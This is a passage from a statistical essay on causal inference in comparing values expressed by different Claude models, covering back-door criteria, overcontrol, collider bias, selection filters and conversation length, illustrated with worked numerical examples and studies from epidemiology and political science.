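The two matched tasks leave out most of what people did with Opus, including its most common task, writing academic papers and other scholarly content (17.2%).

The matched groups aren't identical either. The team paired task groups with similar descriptions, but the first Sonnet sample's group was for "structured creative fiction", while the Opus group covered creative writing and storytelling. If one group contained more short stories and the other more erotica, some difference in tasks would remain. By the product formula, if two kinds of fiction request had rates of strong support that differed by 50 points, their proportions would have to differ by 37 points between the samples to produce the whole 18.5-point lead. Imperfect matching could easily explain a few points of the lead, but probably not all of it.

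Privacy rules set a harder limit because they left the team with only aggregated statistics, which could relate just one attribute at a time to the model version. The team could compare creative writing across the two models, but it couldn't also check whether people writing fiction with Opus used the same languages or expressed the same values as those using Sonnet. The 2026 study controlled for task, topic and user values together.

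The samples also come from different times. The team collected the Opus and 3.7 Sonnet conversations after 3.7 Sonnet came out, when Claude 3 Opus was about a year old. People who still chose Opus then may have been unusual in ways that a task label doesn't capture. The published comparison gives percentages without sample sizes, so readers can't tell whether the 0.0% for software comes from fifty conversations or five thousand.

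### The back-door criterion

So far the argument has assumed that task is the right thing to hold constant. The usual test for this is Pearl's back-door criterion, which Cinelli and colleagues state formally. A back-door path is a path between the model and the expressed values that starts with an arrow pointing into the model, such as model ← task → warmth. A set of controls Z meets the criterion if

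1. the model doesn't affect anything in Z, directly or indirectly, and
2. Z blocks every back-door path.

When both conditions hold, the average outcome if everyone used model W is

E[Y(W)] = sum over z of P(z) × E[Y | model is W, Z = z]

Here P(z) is the share of all conversations, with any model, in which the controls have the value z. The left side describes what would happen if everyone used W, which nobody has observed, but the right side can be calculated from ordinary logs. Subtracting the same expression for R gives the total effect. When task is the only control, this is the adjusted difference from the breakup and business-plan example, which measures what the model caused when the conditions above hold.

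Task and topic labels meet the first condition if they describe the user's initial request, but may fail it if they describe the whole conversation, since the model can change its direction.

The second condition is more forgiving than it might appear. Task doesn't have to be the reason someone chose a model, as long as it lies on the path in a place where controlling for it blocks the path. Suppose an employer pays for Opus, and the job also determines what the employee asks for:

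model ← job → task → warmth

Nobody here chose Opus because of a task, but controlling for task still blocks the path. Controlling for the product can work in a similar way. If the kind of work someone does leads them to Claude Code, and Claude Code determines the model, the path is

model ← product ← kind of work → warmth

and comparing conversations within one product blocks it, even if nobody has recorded the kind of work.

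The trouble comes from paths that avoid task and topic altogether. Jin and Syrgkanis describe a reader who likes concise prose, picks a model with a reputation for it, and then rates its summaries more favourably. For expressed values, the equivalent is a person who enjoys friendly conversation, picks Sonnet for its warmth, and writes in a friendly tone that would draw warmer replies from any model:

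model ← taste → tone → warmth

This person may look warmer than an Opus user in every task, including debugging. Even an accurate task label will not block the path. Jin and Syrgkanis treat such traits as an unobserved "user state" and rely on a small randomized experiment rather than listing them all.

This is also the best reason to control for the values that users express before the model replies. If someone's opening message says they want encouragement, they had that wish before the model's first reply, and it partly reveals the taste that led them to the model. Controlling for it should remove some of the confounding that remains after controlling for task and topic.

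The formula also needs conversations with both models for every task it covers. On OpenRouter, roleplay is a small part of Claude's use, and programming is a small part of DeepSeek's, so an adjusted comparison of the two would rest on their least typical users. Regression will still produce an estimate by assuming that differences seen in one task carry over to another. It is safer to compare only the tasks that both models handle often, and to name them. Narrow categories make this harder because a task like "Gothic short stories in Dutch" may turn up with only one of the models, but a broad category like "fiction" may hide important differences between requests.

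Task and topic are most convincing as controls when the labels come from the opening request and the conversations come from the same product, type of account and few weeks. Even then, a user's taste can affect which model they choose. It can't when software chooses the model from the text of the request alone, and controlling for the features the software uses then blocks every back-door path. But if the software sends all coding requests to one model and all fiction requests to another, there is no task on which to compare the two models.

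## When a control removes part of the model's effect

A control that the model affects fails the back-door criterion. If a user asks for comfort partly because of the model's earlier replies, holding the user's values constant removes the part of the model's effect that runs through the user. Statisticians call this overcontrol, and it is a mistake only if the analyst wants to estimate the model's total effect.

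### How much the control removes

Let M be 1 for one model and 0 for another, and suppose a company assigns users to them at random. U is how strongly a user expresses some value during the conversation, and Y is how much warmth the later replies express. The simplest way to write this down is a pair of equations:

U = αM + e

Y = βM + γU + e′

Here α is the difference the model makes to what users say, and γ is the difference that users' words make to the replies. β is the difference between the two models' replies to users who say the same things. The terms e and e′ stand for everything else that affects U and Y. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

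Y = (β + αγ)M + γe + e′

A plain comparison of the two averages therefore estimates the total effect, β + αγ. If the analyst adds U to the regression, and e and e′ are unrelated, the coefficient on M becomes β, which leaves out αγ. In the W and R example, αγ is 0.3 × 0.4, or 12 of the 22 points.

Removing αγ can widen the gap instead of shrinking it. A blunt model might answer any given message with 10 points less warmth than its rival, while its users ask for gentler treatment 20 percentage points more often than the rival's users do. If such a request raises warmth by 40 points, the total effect is −10 + 0.2 × 40 = −2 points. The requests make up most of the difference in warmth, but the controlled comparison still gives a gap of 10 points. When an analyst controls for many user values at once, as Anthropic did, the part removed is a sum of such products, one for each value, and some of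 them may cancel.

Cinelli and colleagues list this structure as Model 11 in their catalogue of good and bad controls. In their Model 12, the control is a consequence of the mediator rather than the mediator itself, and adjusting for it removes part of the effect. Labels for user values resemble the control in Model 12, because the AI model's replies depend on everything the user wrote, which the label captures only roughly.

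The linear model shows how much a rough label removes. Let the label be L = U + v, where v is labelling error unrelated to anything else. Let ρ be the share of the variation in L, among users of the same model, that comes from U and not from error. If the analyst controls for L, the coefficient on M is

β + (1 − ρ)αγ

Controlling for a perfect label (ρ = 1) removes the whole indirect effect, while controlling for a useless one (ρ = 0) removes none of it. With a label in between, the estimate is neither the total effect nor the direct effect. The estimate also depends on the labeller, so if a company switched to a better one, the estimated gap between two models could change even though the models had not.

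Real labels miss many user values. The labeller that Huang and colleagues used recorded user values in only 45.1% of conversations, but when asked how Claude responded to the user's values, it found values in 64.3%. So the user-value label was blank in at least about three in ten of those conversations. If the labels in the 2026 study are similarly incomplete, its controls removed only part of each αγ.

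Some variables that the model affects can be controlled for without biasing the estimate. For example, a faster model shortens the user's wait. If waiting time doesn't affect the values in the replies and shares no hidden cause with them, controlling for it makes the estimate somewhat less precise but doesn't bias it.

### Evidence that models change what users write

How much this matters depends on α, which is a difference between models. If every chatbot made people more open by the same amount, α would be zero and the control would remove nothing. The most useful evidence therefore comes from experiments that randomly assign people to different models or to different versions of the same model.

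The cleanest measurement concerns image generators and comes from *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024). In December 2023, the researchers gave 1,893 people a target image and at least ten attempts to reproduce it by writing prompts. They assigned people, without telling them which, to OpenAI's DALL-E 2, its more capable successor DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 in which GPT-4 rewrote the prompts without the user's knowledge. Images made by people using DALL-E 3 without rewriting scored 0.0164 higher on similarity to the target than those made by DALL-E 2 users, a difference of about 0.19 standard deviations. The DALL-E 3 users without rewriting also wrote prompts 24% longer than DALL-E 2 users did, and the difference in length grew over the ten attempts.

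To find out where the gain came from, the team ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts through DALL-E 3, which raised the score by 0.0084, or 51% of the total gain. Switching to the prompts DALL-E 3 users wrote added another 0.0079, or 48%. An analyst who kept the DALL-E 2 users' prompts fixed would have missed about half of what people gained from the better model.

In the reverse swap, prompts written by DALL-E 3 users scored only 0.0020 higher on DALL-E 2 than its own users' prompts, a difference indistinguishable from zero. The longer prompts helped only DALL-E 3, which could make use of them, so γ differed between the two models. Splitting the gain in this order attributes 0.0144 of it, or 88%, to the model and 12% to the prompts.

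Something similar may happen with expressed values. Anthropic lists mirroring the user's tone and formality as a distinctive behaviour of Sonnet 4.6. If the user's tone affects Sonnet's replies more than Opus's, a single γ can't describe both models.

The experiment shows that α can be large, but it is probably smaller in ordinary chat. Participants had a fixed goal, a cash bonus for the best results and immediate feedback on every attempt, all of which push people to adapt. The experiment also measured image quality rather than values.

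### Warmer chatbots and what users disclose

Two four-week trials address the question more directly. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) assigned 981 people to a text version of GPT-4o, a neutral voice version or an emotionally engaging voice version. The two voice versions had different instructions, which changed what the chatbot said as well as how it sounded. On average, 43% of the engaging version's messages were empathetic, compared with 29% of the neutral version's.

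A language model then scored how much users disclosed. People who talked to the engaging voice revealed more information and more of their thoughts than people who talked to the neutral voice, but they expressed feelings at about the same level. By some word counts, people who talked to the neutral voice used more emotional language. So the large difference in the chatbot's warmth changed some of what users said, but not their expression of feelings, where one would most expect an effect. The analysis was exploratory. People who typed disclosed more than either voice group, but typing is also more private than speaking, so that difference is weak evidence about models.

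In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied warmth more precisely by adjusting the internal activations of Llama-3.1-70B. They created five versions, ranging from cold and formal to actively relationship-seeking, and assigned 2,028 British adults to them for short conversations every weekday. Compared with users of the relationship-avoiding versions, users of the relationship-seeking ones said they were more comfortable disclosing personal information (by 2.5 points on a 100-point scale), relied on the chatbot more (2.7 points) and believed more strongly that AI is conscious (4.9 points).

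These effects are modest and come from questionnaires, not from what people typed. They also didn't rise steadily with warmth. Attachment, which includes comfort with disclosure, was highest with the moderately relationship-seeking version and lower at the extreme, so an analyst can't guess α from how warm a model is. A separate group that had only one conversation showed no reliable change in beliefs about consciousness a month later. Some effects on users may take weeks to build up, and a sample of real conversations will include people who have used the same model for months.

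Values themselves can also change, at least briefly. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked 200 American adults to advise people facing real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in a city their partner doesn't want to live in. In one of three rounds, participants first discussed the dilemma with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash, or read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. The models had instructions not to recommend anything or argue for any value. Even so, people who had chatted with a model then gave more weight to personal interests, relative to social ones, than people who had read the summary. The shift was 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale, and it had almost disappeared by the next task.

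All three models shifted people in nearly the same direction and by similar amounts, so most of that influence cancels when you subtract one model from another. But with 50 people per model, the experiment could easily have missed a difference between models of the size that matters in Anthropic's data.

The participants' written advice also kept words and ideas from their own chats. The advice was more similar to those chats than to another person's chat with the same model about the same dilemma. If people also reuse a model's wording during a conversation, a value the labeller credits to the user may have come from the model's previous reply.

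The best counter-evidence comes from a narrow task. In *Mind the Style* (Derner, Kučera and colleagues, 2026), 312 people used either a friendly or a brisk chatbot to help them find an embassy on a map. The friendly version left people more satisfied, and more of them succeeded (76% against 62%). Yet they didn't send more messages, write longer ones or adopt a friendlier style. Some categories of words rose and fall together between user and chatbot, but that correlation doesn't show which was copying the other. *Mind the Style* suggests that short exchanges with a well-defined goal leave people little room to adapt.

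Together, the trials suggest that α is close to zero when someone needs a specific answer and somewhat larger in open-ended or personal conversations. The conversations in Anthropic's studies are mostly of the second kind, because the filter keeps only subjective ones. None of the trials labeled the values in what users wrote, so nobody has yet directly estimated α for the controls Anthropic used.

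As a rough estimate, suppose one model leads 5% more of its users to express some value, and expressing it moves the replies by half a standard deviation along an axis. The control then removes 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 standard deviations. That is half of the smallest gap between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, but only about 7% of the 0.38 gap between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 on Deference vs. Caution. It would take several values shifting in the same direction to hide a difference that large.

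### Mirrored values and who spoke first

Huang and colleagues measured value mirroring, where the user and Claude express the same value. This looks like direct evidence of influence. Among conversations in which the user expressed a value, mirroring occurred in 20.1% of those where Claude supported the user's values and 15.3% of those where it reframed them, but only 1.2% of those where it strongly resisted them.

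The difference between 20.1% and 1.2% follows partly from how the categories are defined. One would expect Claude to express the same value as the user less often when it opposes the user's values than when it supports them.

Some matches would also occur without any influence from the user. Claude expresses "professionalism" in 22.9% of all the subjective conversations, so a user who mentioned it would see it in Claude's replies about that often even if Claude took no account of what users said. The task can produce matches too, since a cover letter calls for professionalism from both the user and Claude.

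Even when a match between the user's value and Claude's does reflect influence, it doesn't show who influenced whom. One user writes, "I want my essay to sound authentic," and Claude helps with that. Another asks for help with an essay, Claude suggests making it more authentic, and the user answers that authenticity is exactly what matters to them. Both conversations get the same pair of labels. The user's value is a reasonable control in the first conversation because the user expressed it before Claude replied. In the second, it is a mediator, so controlling for it removes part of Claude's effect.

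The researchers acknowledge that their method doesn't capture whether the user's value or Claude's came first. They say they often assume that Claude's values depend more on the user's than the other way around, because the human "speaks" first and the AI plays a supporting role.

In a conversation with a single user message, the model had no chance to influence what the user said, so controlling for that message doesn't remove any of the model's effect. In longer conversations, this is true only of the user's first message. It is still plausible to assume that influence runs mostly from user to model. *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025) found that models adapt their style strongly to the conversation so far. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (2026) found that in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, users adapt to the model less than the model adapts to them,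 and at roughly the same rate as people adapt to each other.

But this doesn't make the control safe. The amount removed is αγ, so for any given α, the control removes more of the model's effect when replies follow the user more closely (a larger γ). Evidence that α is near zero would justify the control, but the finding that people adapt to chatbots about as much as they adapt to other people doesn't show that. This finding is only indirect evidence about α, because it concerns style rather than values, and adaptation to chatbots in general rather than a difference between two of them.

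### User values, topic and task

Of Anthropic's three controls, user values are the easiest for a model to change, because a single sentence in any message is enough to change the label.

A model's replies can change the topic of a conversation. Suppose a user wants help with a resignation letter, the model replies with a question about what went wrong at work, and twenty messages later the conversation is about burnout. A topic label based on the whole conversation may then be "mental health". If one model's replies include such questions more often than another's, controlling for topic removes some of the resulting difference in warmth from the comparison.

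The nearest thing to experimental evidence on this is the trial by Fang and colleagues, who sorted users' conversations into 15 categories. People with the engaging voice made more small talk and asked fewer factual questions than people in the other two groups. People with the neutral voice asked for advice and for explanations of concepts more often than those with the engaging voice. Two thirds of the participants were told to discuss a set subject each day, which probably reduced these differences. The figures don't show whether conversations drifted after they began or whether people started them differently after learning what their chatbot was like.

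A change of topic can also change what users say about themselves. Kirk and colleagues assigned both topics and chatbots, so they could measure the effect of topic but couldn't observe topics drifting. Discussing emotional subjects instead of politics raised people's comfort with disclosure by 6.7 points, nearly three times the effect of a relationship-seeking chatbot. A model that only steered people toward personal subjects might therefore change the values they express more than one that was warmer without changing the subject.

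Task is the most stable of the three because people usually arrive with one, but it can expand during the conversation. A user who wanted feedback on a business plan may accept an offer to rewrite it, and rewriting then arguably becomes the main task. Anthropic lists suggesting next steps among Opus 4.7's distinctive behaviours, whereas Opus 4.6 tends to stay within the request. If users often accept these suggestions, Opus 4.7's mix of tasks will differ from Opus 4.6's partly because of its own behaviour. Anthropic doesn't report how often users accept them.

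Over repeated use, the opening request comes to depend partly on the model. Someone who finds a model good company will bring it different problems next week, much as the users in Jahani and colleagues' experiment wrote more ambitious prompts once they saw what DALL-E 3 could do. An analyst can treat the opening request as given when estimating the effect of swapping the model for one conversation, but not for a year, because part of the effect over a year is a change in what people ask for.

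### What happens to the axes

In the examples so far, the controls have only changed a model's position on an axis. They can also change which axes the analysis produces if Anthropic applied them before computing the axes, as The Decoder's account implies.

Dimensionality reduction groups values that often appear together, and users' requests are one reason they do. Suppose half of all users say they want comfort. Claude expresses warmth in 70% of conversations with these users and 30% of the others, and it expresses encouragement at the same rates. Suppose also that nothing else links the two values. Both then appear in 0.5 × 49% + 0.5 × 9% = 29% of conversations, compared with the 25% expected if they were unrelated. Because of this excess, dimensionality reduction would place warmth and encouragement at the same end of an axis.

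Now control for the user's wish. Among users who want comfort, the two values appear together in 49% of conversations, which is just what 70% × 70% gives by chance. Among the rest it is 9%, again the chance rate. The link has gone, and so has the reason to put both values on one axis. In general, if two values respond to a user value U with strengths γ₁ and γ₂,

covariance of the two values = γ₁γ₂ × (variance of U) + covariance from other sources

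and controlling for U deletes the first term.

If one model led more users to ask for comfort, its conversations would contain more warmth and encouragement. Applying the controls first would leave no comfort axis to report, so a reader wouldn't see even a small or zero lean on one.

Anthropic had a good reason to work in this order. Without controls, the largest axis might only have separated emotional conversations from technical ones, which would tell us more about users than about Claude. Warmth vs. Rigor remained after the controls, so warm values must appear together for reasons beyond the recorded user values. Those reasons could be Claude's own habits or things users said that the labels didn't cover.

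Adjusting for the controls before comparing the models can cause a further, smaller loss. Suppose an analyst subtracts what the controls predict from each conversation's outcome, then averages the remainder for each model. In the linear model, with r as the correlation between the model and the control, the difference between the averages is β(1 − r²), slightly less than even the direct effect. The prediction has absorbed some of the difference between the models, which happens even when the control is a genuine confounder such as task. Fitting the model and the controls in the same regression avoids this loss. The loss is negligible if the controls barely differ between models, because r² is then tiny.

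Anthropic could use data it already has to find out whether controlling for user values removed or reshaped an axis. It could build the axes twice, once with all the controls and once with only those that describe the opening message, and see whether the same values group together both times.

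## When a control creates a difference that is not there

Controlling for user values isolates the direct effect only if nothing unrecorded affects both what users say and how the model replies, but in real conversations something usually does. People arrive tired, lonely or frightened, and a model can detect this from tone and wording that no label describes. The control can then make two equally warm models look different, in addition to removing part of the model's effect.

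### How the false gap arises

Suppose a company assigns users at random to models A and B, and half of the users are in distress. Both models detect distress from the user's tone and show warmth to 60% of distressed users and 20% of the others. The labels don't cover distress. The models differ only in that B asks more questions, so its users more often voice an emotional value, such as a wish for comfort. Assume that voicing the value doesn't change the replies, which rules out overcontrol.

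| Users who voice the value | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Distressed | 50% | 90% |
| Not distressed | 10% | 50% |

The raw comparison is correct. Each model shows warmth in 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 40% of its conversations, so there is no gap.

Now look only at users who voiced the value. Out of 100 distressed and 100 other users of A, 50 + 10 = 60 voiced it. With B, 90 + 50 = 140 did. Their rates of warmth are

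A: (50 × 60% + 10 × 20%) / 60 = 53.3%

B: (90 × 60% + 50 × 20%) / 140 = 45.7%

Among users who didn't voice it, the rates are

A: (50 × 60% + 90 × 20%) / 140 = 34.3%

B: (10 × 60% + 50 × 20%) / 60 = 26.7%

B looks 7.6 points colder in both groups, so it also looks 7.6 points colder in any average of the two.

With B, even contented users talk about feelings, so a wish for comfort is weaker evidence of distress than it is with A. Among users who voiced the value, 64% of B's are distressed, compared with 83% of A's. Users who don't voice it are also less distressed with B, because nearly all of B's distressed users do voice it. In both groups, the control therefore compares more distressed A users with less distressed B users. In a causal diagram, controlling for the user value opens the path model → user value ← distress → warmth.

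More data would only make the false gap look more certain. A label for distress would remove the gap, because both models show warmth to 60% of distressed users, whether or not those users voice the value.

### The linear version

The equations for overcontrol need one more variable, an unmeasured cause C, which here is distress:

U = αM + δC + e

Y = βM + γU + λC + e′

As before, M is the model, U the user's value and Y the warmth of the replies. The company assigns M at random, so C is unrelated to it. Controlling for U means comparing users with equal U. If switching models raises U by α, a user of the second model can only have the same U as a user of the first if the rest of U, δC + e, is lower by α. On average, C is then lower by ακ, where κ is the slope of C on what is left of U after removing M. A lower C changes Y by λ for each unit, so the coefficient on M becomes

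β − αλκ

In the example, α, δ and λ are all 0.4 and κ is 0.476, so αλκ is 0.076, the same 7.6 points.

Controlling can therefore give a wrong estimate of even the direct effect. If B were really 5 points warmer than A with every kind of user, the controlled comparison would still show it 2.6 points behind. Cinelli and colleagues draw this structure as a variation on the simple mediator. The estimate of the total effect is unbiased if the analyst does not adjust for the mediator, but adjusting for it biases the estimate of the controlled direct effect.

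The total effect is β + αγ, so the controlled estimate falls short of it by α(γ + λκ). The two errors add up when a need for comfort makes replies warmer both when the user states it and when the model only infers it. The controlled estimate then makes a model that gets users to open up look colder than it is. The regression also overstates how strongly U affects replies, because the coefficient on U is γ + λκ instead of γ.

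Labels that cover a whole conversation create a further problem. A user may say they want comfort because the first reply was warm, so the outcome partly determines the control. Cinelli and colleagues show that controlling for an effect of the outcome generally biases the estimate, even if the treatment affects the control only through the outcome. In that case, the adjusted estimate is reliable only for testing whether the effect is exactly zero. If the model also affects the control in another way, as B does by asking questions, the estimate is unreliable for that test too.

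### When smoking looks protective

This kind of error can reverse a finding in real data, as in the birth-weight paradox. Among US infants with low birth weight in 1991, those born to smokers died at 0.79 times the rate of those born to nonsmokers, although smokers' infants died more often overall.

*Methodological Challenges in International Comparisons of Perinatal Mortality* traces the pattern to Yerushalmy, who found it decades earlier. Smokers' infants did better than nonsmokers' below a birth weight of about 3,000 grams and worse above it. Later studies found the same reversal between twins and single babies, between older and younger mothers, and between women with and without high blood pressure. It seems unlikely that all of these risks protect small babies.

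Hernández-Díaz and colleagues argued in 2006 that unmeasured causes such as birth defects could produce this reversal. *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology* points out that even after adjustment for every common cause of smoking and infant death, the comparison has no causal meaning if birth weight and death still share an unmeasured cause. Randomly assigning the model doesn't solve this problem, because it addresses the causes of M but not those of U.

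It is less certain that this explains the whole paradox. Simulations in *Quantification of collider-stratification bias and the birthweight paradox* produced a reversal when birth weight and mortality had substantial unmeasured causes in common. This shows that the explanation can work, but not that the real causes are that strong. A rival explanation is that the crossing comes from counting deaths among births instead of among all fetuses still at risk. The same problem arises when researchers split an effect into direct and indirect parts. *Does Adjusting for Causal Intermediate Confounders Resolve the Perinatal Crossover Paradox?* describes attempts to do this for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, in which the part of the effect that does not act through early delivery appears to protect infants.

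### How often experimenters make this mistake

Researchers who randomize often undo the benefit in their analysis. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, reviewed 75 articles reporting experiments in three leading political science journals. In 35 of them (46.7%), the analysis controlled for a variable the treatment could have affected, or dropped participants based on one. Nine articles did this with a variable that their own results showed the treatment had changed.

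An experiment with 1,234 people recruited online tested how much damage this can do. Everyone read a short biography of Allison Eid, a judge on the Colorado Supreme Court. A randomly chosen group also read that Donald Trump had named her as a possible nominee for the US Supreme Court. The participants leaned Democratic, and the extra sentence lowered support for keeping her on the Colorado court by 0.214 points on a four-point scale.

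The team then controlled for how far each participant thought Eid's politics were from their own, which it had measured after the biography. The estimate shrank to 0.057 points and was no longer distinguishable from zero. Trump's interest appeared to raise support by 0.257 points among people who placed Eid within one point of themselves on a seven-point ideology scale, but to lower it by 0.460 points among the rest.

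Reading about Trump had made Eid seem more conservative, so the people who felt close to her afterwards were more conservative. They averaged 4.63 on the ideology scale, compared with 3.65 for those who felt close to her without having read about Trump. Comparing people who felt equally close to Eid therefore meant comparing conservatives with centrists. Perceived closeness corresponds to a user value in a comparison of models, and an analyst who reported 0.057 as the direct effect of the endorsement would be making the mistake described above.

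This problem is probably not limited to political science. Montgomery and colleagues cite a separate estimate that up to four in five observational studies in top journals may have it.

### Filters are controls too

An analyst can make this mistake without adding anything to a regression, because keeping only some conversations controls for whatever determined which ones were kept. Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins (2004), in *A structural approach to selection bias*, define selection bias as conditioning on a common effect. In a case described in *Collider bias*, Sackett found that hospital patients with diseases of the joints and limbs were much more likely to have respiratory disease (an odds ratio of 4.06, among 257 patients). The association disappeared in a broader sample of 2,783 people. Either illness can put someone in hospital, so studying only inpatients had created the association.

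The filter in the 2025 study by Huang and colleagues has the same structure if the model affects which conversations pass. The labeller had to decide whether the task required subjective judgement, but it saw the whole transcript, including the model's replies. Its prompt also covered conversations that change along the way, such as one that starts with the name of France's capital and moves on to why Paris became the capital. A model that raises the second question unprompted could make a factual conversation more interpretive.

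The filter kept 44.0% of the main sample and 43.1% of the Claude 3.7 Sonnet sample, but 62.1% of the Claude 3 Opus sample (9,218 of 14,841 conversations). Most of that difference is probably because people used Opus for a lot of academic and creative writing. Some of it could come from Opus treating ordinary questions as matters of judgement, but the percentages alone don't show how much each contributed.

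An invented case shows why the second possibility matters. Let 40% of requests be clearly subjective, 40% clearly factual and 20% borderline. Model A gives personal advice on the borderline requests, so the filter keeps them. Model B sticks to facts, so the filter drops them. Both models show warmth in 50% of clearly subjective conversations and 20% of borderline ones. Then

A: (40 × 50% + 20 × 20%) / 60 = 40%

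B: 50%

A looks 10 points colder only because the filter kept more of its drier conversations. The two models are equally warm with every kind of request.

This problem probably affects comparisons between Opus and Sonnet less for creative writing than for software. The filter counts fiction as subjective whichever model writes it, but coding requests can fall on either side. Its own examples class "Debug this function" as objective and a question about how to design an application as subjective.

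Anthropic describes the 2026 sample as conversations in which the user gave Claude a subjective task. That wording emphasizes the user's request, which is safer to judge than Claude's reply, provided the labeller didn't also rely on the replies. The study then took equal numbers of conversations from each model, so the final sample sizes don't show whether one model's conversations passed the filter more often than another's.

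A filter can create a false difference even when the same share of each model's users passes it. In a variant of the distressed-users example, A still leads 50% of distressed users and 10% of the others to voice the emotional value, while B now leads 10% of distressed users and 50% of the others to do so. Exactly 30% of each model's users voice the value. If an analyst kept only those users, A would show warmth in 53.3% of conversations and B in 26.7%, because most of A's remaining users are distressed and most of B's aren't. Among users who didn't voice the value, B would look 11.4 percentage points *warmer*, and averaging the two groups by size would bring the gap back to zero. Filtering discards this second group, which would have cancelled the error.

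### Conversation length

Both the model and the user's purpose affect how long a conversation lasts. Length is still a tempting control because a longer conversation gives a model more chances to express any value.

In a hypothetical example, half of users want company and half want an answer, and two models both show warmth to 60% of the first group and 20% of the second. With either model, 80% of the users who want company stay past ten messages. Of those who want an answer, 40% stay that long with model A, which ends every reply with a question, and 10% with model B. Among the long conversations, A shows warmth in 46.7% and B in 55.6%. A looks almost 9 points colder because it keeps more of the users who only wanted an answer.

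Comparing the models' fifth replies has the same flaw, since some users leave after the third. *Avoiding Post-Treatment Bias in Audit Experiments* (Coppock, 2018) examines a similar problem in an earlier experiment, in which US election officials received e-mails asking how to vote, signed with either a Latino or a non-Latino white name. Officials answered 64.8% of the e-mails with Latino names and 70.5% of the others. The original researchers also compared how friendly the answers were, which they could do only for officials who had replied. Among those replies, the ones to Latino names were friendly 3.5 percentage points less often, a difference too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

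Tone can be measured only in replies that were sent, and some officials may have answered only the white name, so the two groups of repliers may not be alike. Coppock instead counted a missing reply as "not friendly" and found a 6.1-point gap, clearly different from zero. The data don't show which officials would have answered either name, so for them the results allow almost any difference, from 66 points less friendly to 65 points more. Coppock notes that 7 of 20 experiments on legislators and 9 of 29 on employers had judged responses only among those who responded.

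The same repair works for conversations. An analyst can measure what share of *all* conversations contain a warm fifth reply, counting those that ended earlier as not having one. This comparison is fair, but the result mixes a model's warmth with its ability to keep people talking. The first reply is a better measure of warmth alone, because every conversation has one.

### How large the error is

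A standard defence of controlling for many variables is that collider bias tends to be small. Its size depends mainly on how many arrows in the causal diagram the false association passes through, because each arrow weakens it.

The table shows the false gap, in standard deviations, between two equally used models that don't differ in warmth. Every arrow in the diagram has the same strength, measured as a correlation. The first row shows the gap created by leaving out a confounder, and the others show the gap created by including a collider.

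| Source of the false gap | Arrows of 0.2 | Arrows of 0.3 | Arrows of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out a confounder | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Controlling for something that both the model and the warmth of its replies affect | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| Controlling for a user value that the model and an unmeasured cause of warmth affect | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| Controlling for a collider that precedes the choice of model | 0.003 | 0.02 | 0.13 |

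This ordering matches what epidemiologists have found. Banack, Mayeda and colleagues (2024), in *Collider stratification bias II*, summarize a 2003 comparison by Greenland showing that the bias can be about as large as confounding when exposure and outcome both affect the collider directly. They expect the bias to be smaller when one of the two shares a hidden common cause with the collider instead of affecting it directly.

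Controlling for user values can fall under the second or third row. The third row applies if the user's distress precedes their statement of values. The second applies if the user shares their values because earlier replies in the conversation were warm, and the control may then distort the estimate as much as the confounder it was meant to remove.

The table also assumes that both models react to users in the same way. *The Magnitude and Direction of Collider Bias for Binary Variables* (2016), by Nguyen, Dafoe and Ogburn, points out that Greenland's calculations made a similar assumption. Banack and colleagues warn that the bias can be quite different when such reactions vary, for instance if one model responds to distress more strongly than the other. The bias also depends on how common the hidden cause is. If 2% of users were distressed instead of half, the false gap in the opening example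 would fall from 7.6 points to 0.9.

Experts disagree about real cases too. Obesity sometimes appears to improve survival among cancer patients, and one possible explanation is that the association arises from studying only people who already have cancer. *The Obesity Paradox in Cancer* cites work for and against this explanation, including work by Sperrin and colleagues, who calculated that the bias is far too small to explain the pattern.

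The opening example probably overstates the false gap for the values Claude expresses. Its 7.6 points are about 0.16 standard deviations, more than half of the 0.27 that separates Sonnet 4.6 from Opus 4.6 on Warmth vs. Rigor. But the example assumes that B persuades 40 points more of its users to voice the value. If that difference were 5 points, as in the earlier estimate of overcontrol, and everything else stayed the same, the false gap would be about 0.9 points, or 0.019 standard deviations. That is a little over a third of the smallest gap between those two models and far too small to produce the largest. However, Anthropic controlled for many user values at once, and the errors can add up if distress affects a whole group of related values.

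### Colliders that come before the choice of model

The last row of the table concerns M-bias, named after the shape of its diagram. M-bias is the main objection to controlling for values in the user's opening message, which the model can't have influenced.

Suppose people who use chatbots a lot tend to pick Opus and have also learned to say what they want at the start. Distressed people also say what they want, and their tone draws warmer replies from any model. The path is then

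model ← experience → opening value ← distress → warmth

If experience and distress are unrelated, this path carries no association until the analyst controls for the opening value. Among people who open with a wish for comfort, experienced users are then less likely to be distressed than inexperienced ones, so Opus looks colder because its users are experienced.

The statistician Donald Rubin and the computer scientist Judea Pearl argued over a case like this. Rubin advised adjusting for everything measured before treatment, including seat-belt use in a study of smoking and lung cancer. Pearl objected that wearing a seat belt may reflect both a person's attitude to social norms, which affects smoking, and their attitude to health, which affects lung cancer. Adjusting for it would then link the two attitudes and bias the result.

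Ding and Miratrix (2014), in *To Adjust or Not to Adjust?*, worked out the size of the problem for linear models. With the four arrows written as correlations a, b, c and d, the bias is

abcd / (1 − (ab)²)

for each standard deviation of the treatment. (Two equally used models are two such standard deviations apart, so the table doubles this.) A product of four modest correlations is tiny, which is why the last row is so much smaller than the first.

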